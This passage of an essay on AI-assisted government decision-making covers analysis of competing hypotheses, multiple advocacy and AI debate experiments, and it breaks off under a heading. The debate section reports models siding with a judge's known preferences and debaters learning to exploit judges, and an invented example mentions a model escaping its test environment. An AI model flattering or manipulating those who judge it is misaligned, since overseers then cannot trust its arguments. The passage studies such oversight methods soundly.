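At a loss of 80, the pause is better only when p is above 0.25. One minister should therefore act on the first breach and the other on the second, though they agree on every fact. An AI that proposes "pause after two quarters with a breach" has assumed how much weight to give a disaster, a starting estimate of the risk, and how good the auditors are. A minister who accepts the trigger without asking about these assumptions has deferred to the AI as much as if it had said "choose audit".

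An adviser can also hide a verdict behind a condition that will never be met. "Pause if every major power agrees to do the same" is, in practice, advice not to pause. The minister can ask the AI how likely each condition is to be met within a year, and when it would have been met over the past two years. If the answer is every month or never, she needs a different condition.

A trigger she has chosen and understood has advantages over a verdict. Parliament can debate it and she can settle it before an incident, when companies and the press are putting less pressure on her. A single trigger also fits in a sentence, which helps with leaders who have little patience for conditions.

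The problem with binding triggers is that they can't take account of what the minister learns later. The second breach might turn out to be a harmless fault in the auditors' own software, and an automatic pause would then override her judgment just when she had relevant information. It would be better if the trigger required her to decide. For example, if auditors report breaches in two quarters, she would have to order the pause within ten days or publish her reasons for not doing so. She could still choose badly, but she would have to respond to the warning.

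Who reports the breaches matters as much as the number. Dewar and colleagues note that people outside the planners' organisation may have to monitor some signposts, and *Designing monitoring arrangements for collaborative learning about adaptation pathways* discusses who should monitor what, when and for whom. For the pause decision, the auditors should report directly to the minister's office and to parliament, and neither the companies nor an AI system made by one of them should decide what counts as a breach.

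## Structured methods from intelligence analysis

A warning sign can have more than one explanation. If a leading laboratory announced that it had stopped training its largest model, the minister would want to know why. Stopping over safety concerns would be evidence that further training is dangerous, but stopping for lack of chips would be almost no evidence either way. Intelligence analysts often choose between rival explanations like these, and their agencies have adopted step-by-step methods for doing so, called structured analytic techniques. AI systems can now carry out the steps.

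### Why agencies adopted them

The United States justified its 2003 invasion of Iraq partly by intelligence assessments that the country was hiding weapons of mass destruction, but nobody found any. According to The Cipher Brief's *What AI Can and Can't Do for US Intelligence*, later reviews by Congress found that the reporting was much weaker, and the sources more questionable, than intelligence officers had realised or made clear. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, give the example of an informant code-named Curveball, who made up his claims about working on Iraqi biological weapons.

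Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, and others first developed structured techniques as optional aids. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the intelligence failure over Iraq, Congress passed a law in 2004 requiring American agencies to use them, and Britain and other Western countries made similar reforms. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, recount this history and criticize agencies for adopting most of the techniques because they seemed sensible, with little effort to test whether they worked.

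Four of the techniques could help with the minister's question:

- Key assumptions check: analysts write down what their conclusion takes for granted and ask whether each assumption holds. Assumption-based planning starts in much the same way.
- Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH): analysts compare every piece of evidence with every explanation, then favour the explanation with the least evidence against it.
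- Premortem: before committing to a conclusion, a team imagines that it has turned out to be wrong and writes down how that could have happened.
- Red teaming: a group works out what an opponent would think and do. This is different from the red teams that try to make AI models misbehave, and from a devil's advocate, who argues against a conclusion without playing the opponent.

Researchers have tested ACH more than the other three. As in evaluative AI, people look at the evidence on every option, but in ACH they rate the evidence themselves.

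### ACH step by step

Suppose that an invented company has paused training for three months, and the minister uses ACH to work out why. The method has eight steps:

1. List the hypotheses. The company paused because of a safety problem, a shortage of compute (computing power), or politics, such as a wish to influence a vote on AI law.
2. List the evidence. The minister has six items.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses in columns and the evidence in rows. Working along one row at a time, rate how well each item fits each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent).
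4. Remove evidence that doesn't help to separate the hypotheses. The company's statement that it paused for safety goes, because it would probably have said so whatever the reason.
5. Add up only the negative ratings for each hypothesis. The one with the smallest total is the most likely.
6. Check how much the result depends on a few ratings.
7. Report the conclusions.
8. Name future events to watch for, which work like signposts.

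After the fourth step, five items remain:

| Evidence | Safety | Compute shortage | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model got out of its test environment two weeks earlier | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| The safety team has to approve the restart | +2 | −1 | 0 |
| The company rented out spare chips during the pause | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| The announcement came three days before the vote | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| The company refused to show auditors its incident report | −1 | 0 | 0 |
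| Inconsistency score | −1 | −3 | 0 |

Politics comes out as the most likely explanation, but the sixth step shows that this result is fragile. If the company had refused on police advice, the −1 in the last row of evidence would become 0, and safety would tie with politics. For the eighth step, the minister could watch the restart, because resuming training the day after the vote with nothing fixed would point to politics.

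### What is wrong with the arithmetic

The politics hypothesis ranks first even though only one item supports it, and weakly, while two items strongly support the safety hypothesis. If positive ratings counted too, safety would score +3, politics +1 and the compute shortage −3. Politics does well in ACH because little of the evidence bears on it, so little can count against it. ACH therefore favors vague hypotheses over specific ones.

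Mandel and colleagues suspect that the rule comes from a misreading of the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that evidence can refute a universal claim but never prove it. One black swan refutes "all swans are white". But a single fact can rarely refute a claim about a particular event, such as why one company paused, so it makes little sense to ignore the evidence for that claim.

ACH also has no step for considering how likely each hypothesis was to begin with. Suppose, to keep the sums short, that safety and politics are the only possible reasons, and that nine in ten earlier pauses in the industry were for safety. The minister then learns that the company refused to show its incident report. She thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a company would refuse if it had paused for safety, and a 60 per cent chance if it had paused for politics. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities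 on new evidence, gives:

- Safety: 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27
- Politics: 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06
- Probability of safety: 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.06) = 0.82

The refusal should lower her confidence that the reason was safety from 90 per cent to 82. With ACH, she would count one item against safety and none against politics, and conclude that the reason was politics. But she would need four independent items as strong as this one to make politics the more likely explanation.

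She could add the industry's record to the matrix as a row. If she rated it −2 for politics, safety would lead by one point. But the rating would still be −2 if 99 in 100 earlier pauses had been for safety, because the scale goes no lower.

Scores also depend on how readily a person uses the strongest rating. In an example from Mandel and colleagues, the officials Ford, Green and Hill agree on the evidence but reach three different conclusions. All three think that five items count mildly against hypothesis A and that three items count more strongly against hypothesis B. They each give A a total of −5. Ford rates all three items against B at −2, for a total of −6, so he thinks A is more likely. Green rates two of them at −2 and one at −1, for a total of −5 and a tie. Hill rates each at −1, for a total of −3, so B comes out as more likely.

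People using ACH may also count the same evidence twice. Karvetski and Mandel cite an experiment in which people using the method tended to rate two perfectly correlated facts as separate evidence. For example, if two newspapers reported the same leaked memo about the company, the minister might treat the reports as two pieces of evidence.

### The trials

According to the Federation of American Scientists (2006), Robert Folker, a US Air Force sergeant, found in January 2000 that ACH offered a significant advantage over less formal approaches. Later trials have mostly found no benefit.

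Mandel and colleagues tested 50 British intelligence analysts who had signed up for a training course and had 14 months' experience on average. A random half learned ACH before the test and used its eight steps. The others learned it afterwards and could work however they liked. Everyone read about a man from a region where four tribes made up 5, 20, 30 and 45 per cent of the population. They also learned 12 facts about him, such as his age group and the languages he spoke, and how common each trait was in each tribe. They estimated the probability that he belonged to each tribe. By Bayes' theorem, the right answers were 8, 15, 46 and 31 per cent.

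| | Used ACH | Free to choose a method |
|---|---|---|
| Average error of the estimates (random guesses: 0.33) | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Sum of the four probabilities (should be 100%) | 177% | 154% |
| Correlation between how useful they rated each fact and how useful it was | 0.68 | 0.17 |

The gaps in the first two rows could be due to chance, so the trial is better evidence that ACH didn't help than that it did harm. ACH users were much better at recognising which facts were useful, but this did not make their estimates more accurate. Mandel and colleagues suggest that rating one piece of evidence at a time made analysts think carefully about it, but that the scoring rule then made poor use of what they had learned.

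A 2019 paper by Dhami, Belton and Mandel examined how the same analysts used information. Karvetski and Mandel report that the ACH group was less likely to use the sizes of the tribes, and less likely to reach final conclusions that matched the judgments they had just made. Four in five of the analysts who were free to choose a method drew up a matrix. The trial therefore compared ACH's rules with the analysts' own ways of organising evidence, and doesn't show that setting out evidence in a table is useless.

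Martha Whitesmith's 2019 research tested whether ACH reduces confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes, and the effect of the order in which people receive evidence. According to Karvetski and Mandel, ACH reduced neither.

Karvetski and Mandel ran their own online experiment with 227 Canadian graduates to answer the objection that real evidence doesn't come with exact percentages. In six cases, participants judged whether a graffiti suspect was a gang member or a street artist. Each case included a background check that made one of these "likely" or "highly likely", and claims from two informants with reliability grades like those NATO uses. Participants had translated the terms into probabilities before seeing any cases, so Karvetski and Mandel could work out what each person should have concluded by that person's own standards.

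People picked the right hypothesis by those standards about 65 per cent of the time, with no significant difference between those who used ACH and those who didn't. The six cases formed three pairs with identical evidence but the two hypotheses swapped. Answers within a pair differed by 0.22 on average with ACH and 0.18 without it, a small gap on the edge of statistical significance. ACH users also gave weight to worthless evidence. A claim they thought was as likely to be false as true affected their ratings about a third as much as one they were certain was true. But they had only a short introduction to the method, and a trained analyst might not make this mistake.

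The trials are small or use amateurs, and Mandel co-wrote most of them. Whitesmith argues that a study of these biases can have enough statistical power with fewer than 50 participants. That is true for large effects, but a trial of 50 analysts could easily miss a modest effect in either direction.

Many analysts may not have the bias ACH was meant to correct. When 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets compared two hypotheses, 66 per cent balanced the evidence for and against each one, and only 19 per cent relied on supporting evidence alone. Nine people relied only on evidence against the hypotheses, as ACH requires, and three of them changed their answer when the credibility of the evidence changed. The layout of the matrix may also matter. In a test with 161 people at a British university, those who saw the hypotheses in rows, rather than in columns as in ACH, were less likely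 to rely only on supporting evidence.

Mandel and colleagues found that a simple correction to analysts' estimates afterwards worked better than ACH. They adjusted each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100 per cent, which cut the average error from 0.23 to 0.15. Averaging the adjusted estimates of all 50 analysts cut it to 0.09, and most of that gain came from averaging just three analysts' estimates. If an official gave safety, compute and politics probabilities of 60, 40 and 20 per cent, which add up to 120, dividing by 1.2 would turn them into 50, 33 and 17. Part of the improvement didn't depend on the analysts' skill, because averaging random numbers also brought them closer to the right answers. But only averaging the analysts' estimates improved the ranking of the four tribes. The minister could ask three officials for separate estimates in an afternoon.

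### What the trials miss

Defenders of these techniques say that intelligence problems are nothing like the tribe puzzle, because real evidence is vague and nobody gives the analyst a complete list of hypotheses. Mandel and colleagues reply that they see no reason why a method that fails on an easy problem should help with a harder one. *Predicting Serial Position Effects*, a chapter based on a meta-analysis, offers them some support. It found no compelling evidence that confirmation bias or the order of evidence affects intelligence work differently from other judgments.

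Their reply is weaker for the first step of ACH. The analysts in the tribe trial already had all four hypotheses, so the trial couldn't show whether the method helps people think of an explanation they would have missed. There is a little evidence that structured techniques do this. In *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a pilot review by RAND, Artner, Girven and Bruce (2017) examined a limited sample of intelligence publications. The minority that used structured techniques covered a broader range of possible outcomes and implications than the rest. But agencies may have used the techniques on questions that already called for a broad answer, or given them to their more careful analysts. Artner and colleagues draw no definitive conclusion.

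The other main argument for ACH is that it lets readers check the reasoning. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a guide to the method, recommends it for controversial issues where analysts want to leave an "audit trail" of what they considered and how they reached their judgment. If the minister published her matrix, a member of parliament could object to a specific rating. Accuracy scores don't measure this benefit, which may matter more in a public decision about AI than in secret intelligence work.

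Readers can follow an analyst's reasoning from a matrix only if the matrix records it honestly. Most of the British analysts who used ACH sensibly departed from its rule that only evidence against a hypothesis counts, so a reader who saw only their matrices and applied the rule would have misunderstood how they reached their conclusions. Artner and colleagues also found that some publications that used structured techniques left key assumptions and the logic of the method unclear.

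### Techniques that AI systems carry out

Analysts rarely have time to use these methods properly. Robin Dimyanoglu, who writes about intelligence on online threats to organisations, points out that they require trained people working in groups, which takes a long time. *Can AI Do Intelligence Analysis?* (Dimyanoglu, 2026), whose full title includes the answer "Apparently Not", describes a team of AI agents he built as a weekend project to do the analysis.

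*Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested on a larger scale whether the techniques improve language models' output. The researchers gave 15 models 988 cases from six fields, including finance, computer failures and accident investigations. Each case contained the facts from an expert's report without the conclusions, and the models had to propose hypotheses worth investigating. In one version of the test, the models answered directly. In the other, they could choose from 12 structured techniques, including ACH, and apply them in sequence. Another AI model compared the answers in pairs, and the researchers converted its verdicts into ratings similar to those used in chess.

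The techniques had no consistent effect. Kimi K2.5, the weakest model when answering directly, gained 88 points from using them, while Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strongest, lost nearly 60. These shifts are large, since about 360 points separated the best model from the worst. But weaker models didn't gain more in general, so a minister couldn't predict from a model's quality whether telling it to "use ACH" would help. Zhong and colleagues suggest one possible cause of the losses is "candidate compression", in which the process narrows the range of hypotheses.

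The AI judge's ranking of the models closely matched that of human experts overall, which makes its use less of a concern. But the test measured only how good the hypotheses looked, not whether they were true or whether reading them helped people understand the case. Stronger models have appeared since and may respond differently.

REASON, a programme of the American intelligence agencies' research arm, takes a different approach, in which analysts do the analysis and AI looks for weaknesses in it. *LLMs to Fill the Void* describes software that points analysts to relevant information they haven't considered, including evidence against their view, and compares rival explanations to expose gaps in the reasoning. If the minister had written that the company paused for safety, such a tool might point her to the date of the vote.

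### Who fills in the matrix

ACH is meant to make people consider explanations they would otherwise ignore. If an AI lists the hypotheses, finds the evidence and rates it, the minister receives a finished table and can accept its conclusion as easily as she would a recommendation. She may even trust the table more, because it looks carefully made.

The AI may also have invented some of the evidence. A row that reads "internal memo mentions the vote" looks the same whether or not the memo exists. The CIA (2026) warns that analysts may give AI-generated assessments too much weight because they sound authoritative, and that AI systems produce many convincing but wrong hypotheses. Analysts who pass these on may spread an illusion of understanding. At the least, every row should link to a source that an official has opened.

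When an AI completes the matrix, the matrix no longer shows how a person reached the judgment. That weakens the case for ACH as an audit trail and raises the question of who is responsible for the result. The Belfer Center's *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (2024) calls for updating the American directive on analytic standards to make clear who "owns" the analysis.

ACH didn't make people more accurate in the trials. Its clearest benefit in the British trial was that analysts who used it became better at telling which facts were useful, and they had rated those facts themselves. Nobody has shown that people would learn as much from reading an AI's ratings, and it seems unlikely that they would.

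A better division of the work would have the AI search for evidence and do the arithmetic while people assign the ratings. The AI could also suggest hypotheses the minister hadn't thought of, as long as she wrote her own list first. She could replace the scoring rule too, by estimating how likely each piece of evidence would be under each hypothesis and having the software apply Bayes' theorem. This would let others see and dispute her starting assumptions, such as the nine in ten.

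The company's matrix has only 15 ratings, so a busy minister could fill it in herself. A matrix with five hypotheses and 40 pieces of evidence has 200, and her officials would have to share them out. She could have the AI choose the ten most important rows, but its choice could steer her, so she should also rate a few of the other rows, picked at random.

The AI can then rate the same matrix without seeing her answers. Suppose they differ on two ratings. The AI gives the rented chips −1 for the compute shortage where she gave −2, but that hypothesis still comes last. It also gives the refusal to show the incident report 0 for safety where she gave −1, because it claims that company lawyers turn down most such requests. Whether politics beats safety or only ties with it depends on that second rating, so she can ask an official who has dealt with such lawyers whether the claim is true.

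## Advisers who argue opposing cases

When the minister fills in a matrix, she has to be fair to every explanation by herself. She could instead ask different people to argue for different options. When this process is managed, political scientists call it multiple advocacy. AI researchers have tested a similar method called debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides which is right.

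### George's theory

Government departments disagree about policy whether or not a leader wants them to. The political scientist Alexander George thought leaders should organise the disagreement instead of discouraging it. George (1972), in *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, gave the executive three tasks:

- Coverage: make sure that somebody argues for each option worth considering.
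- Balance: make up for differences in the advocates' resources.
- Repair: find faults in the process and correct them before they affect the choice.

A balanced debate requires comparable resources as well as equal speaking time. For George, an advocate's resources include access to the president, responsibility for carrying out the policy, and allies in Congress or the press. In the pause decision, the AI companies would have economists, lawyers and the only detailed data on their models, while a campaign group that wants a pause might have two volunteers. The minister could lend the group a ministry economist and require the companies to share their data.

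George identified nine types of fault by studying cases in which American presidents decided whether to intervene or escalate abroad. He discusses straw-man options, which are a form of option stacking, and "domesticated" dissenters, whose objections become a routine that changes nothing. He also noticed that a lively debate can rest on poor information. In 1954 Eisenhower's advisers argued over whether to intervene at Dien Bien Phu, where Vietnamese forces were besieging the French army. George thought the advocacy was unusually vigorous and effective, but that none of the participants had adequate analysis to support their arguments. A debate about an AI pause could easily have the same flaw.

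George wanted the president's special assistant for national security to act as "custodian" of the process and make sure the president hears a real case for each option. He thought this official shouldn't also advise on policy, defend existing policies in public, protect the president's personal power, or carry out decisions, because each of these jobs conflicts with being neutral.

McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser under Kennedy and Johnson, is the usual example of a custodian who stopped being neutral. According to Destler and Daalder (2019), Johnson disliked debating options and feared that dissent would leak. Bundy adapted by passing on fewer alternative views and arguing more for his own, particularly on Vietnam, where he joined the advisers who favoured escalation. According to one account that George cites, Johnson's White House also shut out Vice-President Humphrey for months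 after he tried to prevent the bombing of North Vietnam in 1965.

### Critics and later tests

In his reply, *Multiple Advocacy*, Destler (1972) objects that George defines the custodian's role carefully but says little about where the custodian would get the power to perform it. An official whose power comes from the president's confidence may hesitate to insist on a debate the president doesn't want, as Bundy's case suggests.

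Destler also points out that a decision doesn't settle what departments will do afterwards. He quotes Kennedy's aide Theodore Sorensen, who observed that a president choosing between conflicting pieces of advice is also choosing between advisers. The president may hesitate to overrule a proud cabinet member, however weak that member's argument.

AI advisers would remove this last problem, because nobody needs to protect a chatbot's pride. But they would be easier to ignore than human ones. *A team of rivals empowers a president*, in Engelsberg Ideas, attributes the influence of George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, to a reputation he had earned independently of Reagan. Reagan usually listened to him, and Shultz threatened to resign several times.

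In his 1988 thesis, *The multiple advocacy strategy and the role of the custodian*, Moens tested the theory on the first two years of Jimmy Carter's presidency, when Carter's system came close to George's model. He studied four issues: deep cuts in nuclear weapons, war in the Horn of Africa, relations with China, and the fall of the Shah of Iran. He found the basic principles sound. But when the advisers broadly agreed, the process didn't produce several options, and the custodian could improve it by joining the debate, which George's rules forbid. Moens concluded that the system eventually broke down because the custodian disregarded the free flow of information and open participation.

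Moens's exception is reasonable as long as the custodian still reports everyone else's views faithfully. *Presidential Decision Making* (Pfiffner, 2005) describes a similar role, the neutral broker, who may advise the president but mustn't use the position to undermine other people's advice.

Thirty years after George's original paper, George and Stern (2002) reviewed the evidence in *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making*. They concluded that practices associated with multiple advocacy had helped to uncover avoidable errors, but that leaders had applied them so unevenly that they were hard to evaluate. George was judging his own theory, so the review's favourable finding is weaker evidence than an independent one would be.

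The best-known comparison is between two decisions on Vietnam. In research that Pfiffner describes, Eisenhower had his advisers debate in front of him before he decided in 1954 not to send ground troops, while Johnson discouraged debate before he escalated the war in 1965. The contrast fits the theory, but the two presidents faced different situations, and nobody can know what Johnson would have done after a better debate. Mitchell objects that the theory expects presidents to adapt to a system that may not suit the way they think.

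### Advocates, devil's advocates and steelmen

Three officials could all put the case for a pause to the minister and be doing different things:

- Ford wants a pause and argues for it. He is a genuine advocate.
- Green prefers audits but argues for a pause because the minister asked for someone to challenge the majority. Green is a devil's advocate.
- Hill prefers pledges but writes the strongest case for a pause that Hill can construct. This is a steelman, the opposite of a straw man, and Hill can test it by asking Ford whether he would sign it.

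The psychologist Irving Janis suggested using a devil's advocate to prevent what he called groupthink, in which a close-knit group stops examining its assumptions. Experiments by Charlan Nemeth suggest that a genuine dissenter works better. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which people discussed how much compensation to award in a case. Each participant learned that two others shared her preference for a low sum. In some groups, a person called B argued for a high sum, either sincerely or because the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. The researchers scripted B's arguments, which were the same in both versions. Afterwards participants listed their thoughts, and the researchers counted how many were the participants' own and how many paraphrased other people's.

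*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) reports that in an earlier study the devil's advocate mainly led people to find more support for what they already thought. The paper's own experiment measured the number and quality of the solutions people proposed. A genuine dissenter did better than three kinds of devil's advocate: one known to agree with the assigned position, one known to disagree with it, and one whose real view nobody knew. Nemeth's explanation, in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that you can't really argue with somebody who is pretending.

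So if anyone in the ministry really wants a pause, the minister should hear from that person before she asks someone else to play devil's advocate. An AI system that argues for a pause on request is closer to a devil's advocate, since it will also argue the opposite if asked. But Nemeth's experiments measured how widely people thought, while the experiments on AI debate measure whether a judge reaches the right answer.

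### Two AI systems before a judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They hoped it would be harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie, so a judge who couldn't find the answer alone could still tell which debater was right. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge can question it. They typically assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time.

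Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges decided whether claims about the disease, such as one about cloth masks, were true. Scientific papers had already settled the answers. Each session had three rounds, and the AI, GPT-4o, could cite sources. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

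| Judges | Debate: right before | Debate: right after | Consultancy: right before | Consultancy: right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical beliefs | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

The gap between debate and consultancy was significant overall and for mainstream judges, but not for sceptical ones. Debate helped mostly by keeping judges from abandoning right answers. Mainstream judges went from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6 per cent of debates and 22.9 per cent of consultancies. When a consultant argued for a falsehood against a judge who had started with the truth, the judge ended with the right answer only 49.3 per cent of the time.

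How much better debate is depends on how often the single adviser is wrong. Rahman and colleagues' figures imply that judges ended up right about 84 per cent of the time when the consultant defended the truth and 37 per cent when it didn't. If q is the chance that the adviser is right, and judges would react in the same way to a more reliable adviser:

accuracy with one adviser = 0.84 × q + 0.37 × (1 − q)

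This equals the 70 per cent accuracy of debate when q is about 0.7. A minister whose adviser is right more often than that would do better to listen to the adviser alone. Nobody knows q for advice on training pauses, and protection against a persuasive adviser who is wrong is worth more when people can't tell how often the adviser is wrong.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study with 507 people and several AI judges, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten little-known scientific and technical developments, such as mirror life. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the true statement and another for the false one, in three turns of up to 100 words. Each person chose a statement before and after the debate.

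| Judge and format | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| People, debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |

People who saw debates made significant gains, but they started well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so part of their improvement may just reflect an unlucky start. Discussion among the judges after the debate added nothing, while combining their separate votes worked better than any other method. The combined-vote result comes from a reanalysis of the same data, and Carro and colleagues call the results for groups of judges preliminary.

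Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved significantly and three small open-source models got worse. Claude Sonnet 4 also got worse, but that could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues suggest that the larger models had little room to improve because they already knew most of the facts. This also means that a person who asked GPT-5.2 directly would have been right far more often than people who read a debate. Debate is therefore most useful when a judge has reasons not to take a model's word.

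Earlier experiments also had mixed results. Carro and colleagues report that short debates didn't help people answer hard reading questions, but that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. When debaters had no such advantage, judges often did about as well by answering directly. The minister is more like the judges who couldn't see the text, because the companies know things about their models that she doesn't. But two chatbots without the companies' internal data would argue from much the same public material that her officials have.

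### Debates with no right answer

All these experiments had a true side and a false side, but *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on questions that have no agreed answer. Most were moral dilemmas, and some asked for opinions, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. The researchers put 300 questions to four models five times each, then reworded them, and kept the 145 on which each model's answer stayed the same. The models then debated one another before an AI judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

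Models won more often when they argued for the view they had stated beforehand. Yet when another AI compared single arguments, it rated those against the model's own view as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. Carro and colleagues suggest that arguing against one's own view may produce more elaborate arguments, as lying does in people. The models may have won more often with their own views because the judge had learned similar opinions. It picked the same side of a question in 78 to 86 per cent of repeated trials, whichever models were debating.

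A minister watching two copies of one chatbot may therefore see an uneven debate, if the chatbot leans towards audits and argues for them more persuasively. Before the debate, the custodian can ask the chatbot several times which option it prefers, and tell her the answer. The custodian should also assign the sides instead of letting the copies choose. When the researchers described a judge whose values conflicted with a model's stated view, the models often chose to defend the judge's side. The minister's chatbot might do the same if it knew which option she preferred.

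Three other findings affect how to run a debate:

- Order: when the debaters spoke in turn, the second one won more often than chance in almost every pairing. Both should write at the same time, without seeing each other's latest argument.
- Skill: o3, the strongest model, won more than 70 per cent of its simultaneous debates. The custodian can run the debate twice with the sides exchanged. If the same model wins both times, skill probably decided it. If the pause wins both times, whoever argues for it, the minister has better grounds to take the case for it seriously.
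- Conviction: all the judges were AI systems, so none of this shows how people would react.

False balance is one problem in policy debates that experiments with right answers can't reveal. Suppose one debater argues that p, the chance of a disaster if training continues, is 0.05, and the other that it is 0.4. If the minister finds both persuasive and gives them equal weight because the debate gave them equal space, she orders a pause. But if the evidence favours the lower figure by nine to one, she should choose audits. To prevent this, each debater can state how confident informed people are in its claim, and an official can check that figure.

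The two sides may also share blind spots. If two copies of one model both leave out government review, the minister won't hear about it from either. Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiment gives some evidence that mixing models helps, though it tested this with judges, not debaters. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge who was alone in having the right answer gave it up 25.8 per cent of the time, while a judge who was alone in having a wrong answer switched to the right one only 17.7 per cent of the time. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels that mixed several models from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent, but slightly lowered the accuracy of seven-judge panels of one model. The mixed panels also used different personas, so the mix of models may not have caused the improvement.

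A debate can also reward rhetoric. Nobody can check a debater's forecast about a pause within 30 days, so a vivid story about lost cancer drugs may persuade the minister more than a careful estimate would. Carro and colleagues mention research in which debaters trained to win also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. The minister can ask each side which fact, if false, would make it give up its case, since a debater that can't name one is unlikely to help her.

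### The pause decision as a debate

Whoever picks the sides controls the list of options. A debate over whether to pause or audit leaves out pledges and government review, however well each side argues. The minister could assign an advocate to each option, including keeping the present rules, and have them all write at the same time. A series of two-sided debates would let the organiser influence the result by choosing their order, as a committee chair can.

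The minister also has to choose between advisers who know different things. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Park and Squintani, 2024) finds a trade-off between an adviser who shares a leader's views but whose information is vague or overlaps with hers, and a more biased adviser with better or more independent information. A lobbyist for an AI company is biased but may know how long it would take to restart training, while an official who shares the minister's views may only tell her what she already thinks. Opposing advocates make the biased source safer to use, because someone else has a reason to correct it. AI advocates could fill the gaps, for example by arguing for an option that nobody in the ministry supports.

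The custodian could be a senior official from a department with no stake in AI policy. Under George's rules, the custodian shouldn't recommend an option, brief the press on AI policy, guard the minister's reputation, or run the audits if she chooses them. To meet Destler's objection, the custodian also needs written powers, such as the right to add an advocate, demand a company's data or delay the final meeting. If everyone agrees, the custodian can follow Moens and argue the missing case, or ask an AI to do it and label the result as an assigned argument. An AI could also count words and check that cited documents exist, but it shouldn't choose the sides, especially if the decision affects its developer.

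Each advocate can write the strongest version of the rival cases and revise it until the rivals accept it. This may not bring the advocates closer to agreement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's project on AI risk, sceptics and concerned experts could summarise each other's arguments well and still hardly changed their forecasts. But the minister would know that the remaining disagreement wasn't a misunderstanding. Three officials could then read the exchange and vote separately before discussing it, since separate votes did best in the 2026 experiment.

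The debate may still leave the two cases equally strong. George discusses an experiment by Joseph Bower in which 58 simulated investment committees, each of three business students, decided by majority or unanimity. Bower recognised that severe conflict can prevent a group from agreeing, but George suggests that a leader who decides after hearing the argument might avoid the deadlock. The minister is such a leader, so she needs to know why the cases are equally strong.

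If the advisers disagree about p, a second round of argument won't help much, and the minister should spend her remaining days looking for evidence that could settle it. If they agree about p but one side thinks a disaster would be much worse than the other does, they disagree about values, and she has to decide for herself how much weight to give a disaster.

A compromise between two options can be worse than either. A three-month pause might cost half as much as a six-month one and do almost nothing for safety, if companies resume where they stopped. It is better for the decision-maker to choose before the debate which option will stand if neither side persuades her. Criminal courts do this by acquitting when they are unsure, because they treat convicting an innocent person as the worse mistake. If a debate about AI training ended in a draw, training would continue under a rule that requires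 proof of danger to stop it, but would stop under a rule that requires proof of safety to continue.

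## AI that asks questions instead of answering

A debate leaves the minister with two sets of answers to judge. In question-led assistance, an AI asks her about her aims, assumptions and reasons, and leaves the answers to her. *Questions* (2025) proposes a "reflection machine" that would question decision-makers about a pending decision and about any recommendation a machine had made.

### What the questions are for

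An AI's questions can do three different jobs:

- Eliciting questions draw out what the person already believes or wants.
- Testing questions check whether those beliefs fit together and whether the person has grounds for them.
- Leading questions guide the person to an answer that the AI already holds.

Suppose the minister tells a chatbot she is leaning towards audits. It asks her eliciting questions about how likely she thinks a disaster is if training continues, and how bad one would be compared with a six-month pause. She puts the chance at 15 per cent and says a disaster would be 20 times as bad as the pause.

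The chatbot then asks a testing question: "If a pause would halve the risk, your figures favour a pause. Would you change a figure, or your choice?" The question relies mostly on her own beliefs. Half of 15 per cent of 20 is 1.5, so the pause would prevent one and a half times as much harm as it caused. She may realise that she gave the 20 without thinking, or that she doubts a pause would halve the risk.

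Finally, it asks, "Since companies would move their training abroad during a pause, wouldn't inspectors achieve more?" This is a leading question because the first half assumes an unproven forecast and the second half makes a recommendation.

*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) describes a chatbot meant to ask only the first two kinds of question. People spend seven minutes with it before discussing a policy in groups of three. It helps them state their view, separate what they know from what they assume, and consider how an opponent might reason. The experiment also uses a simpler version, which covers the same points in three written questions that the minister could answer on paper.

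### Whether questions improve decisions

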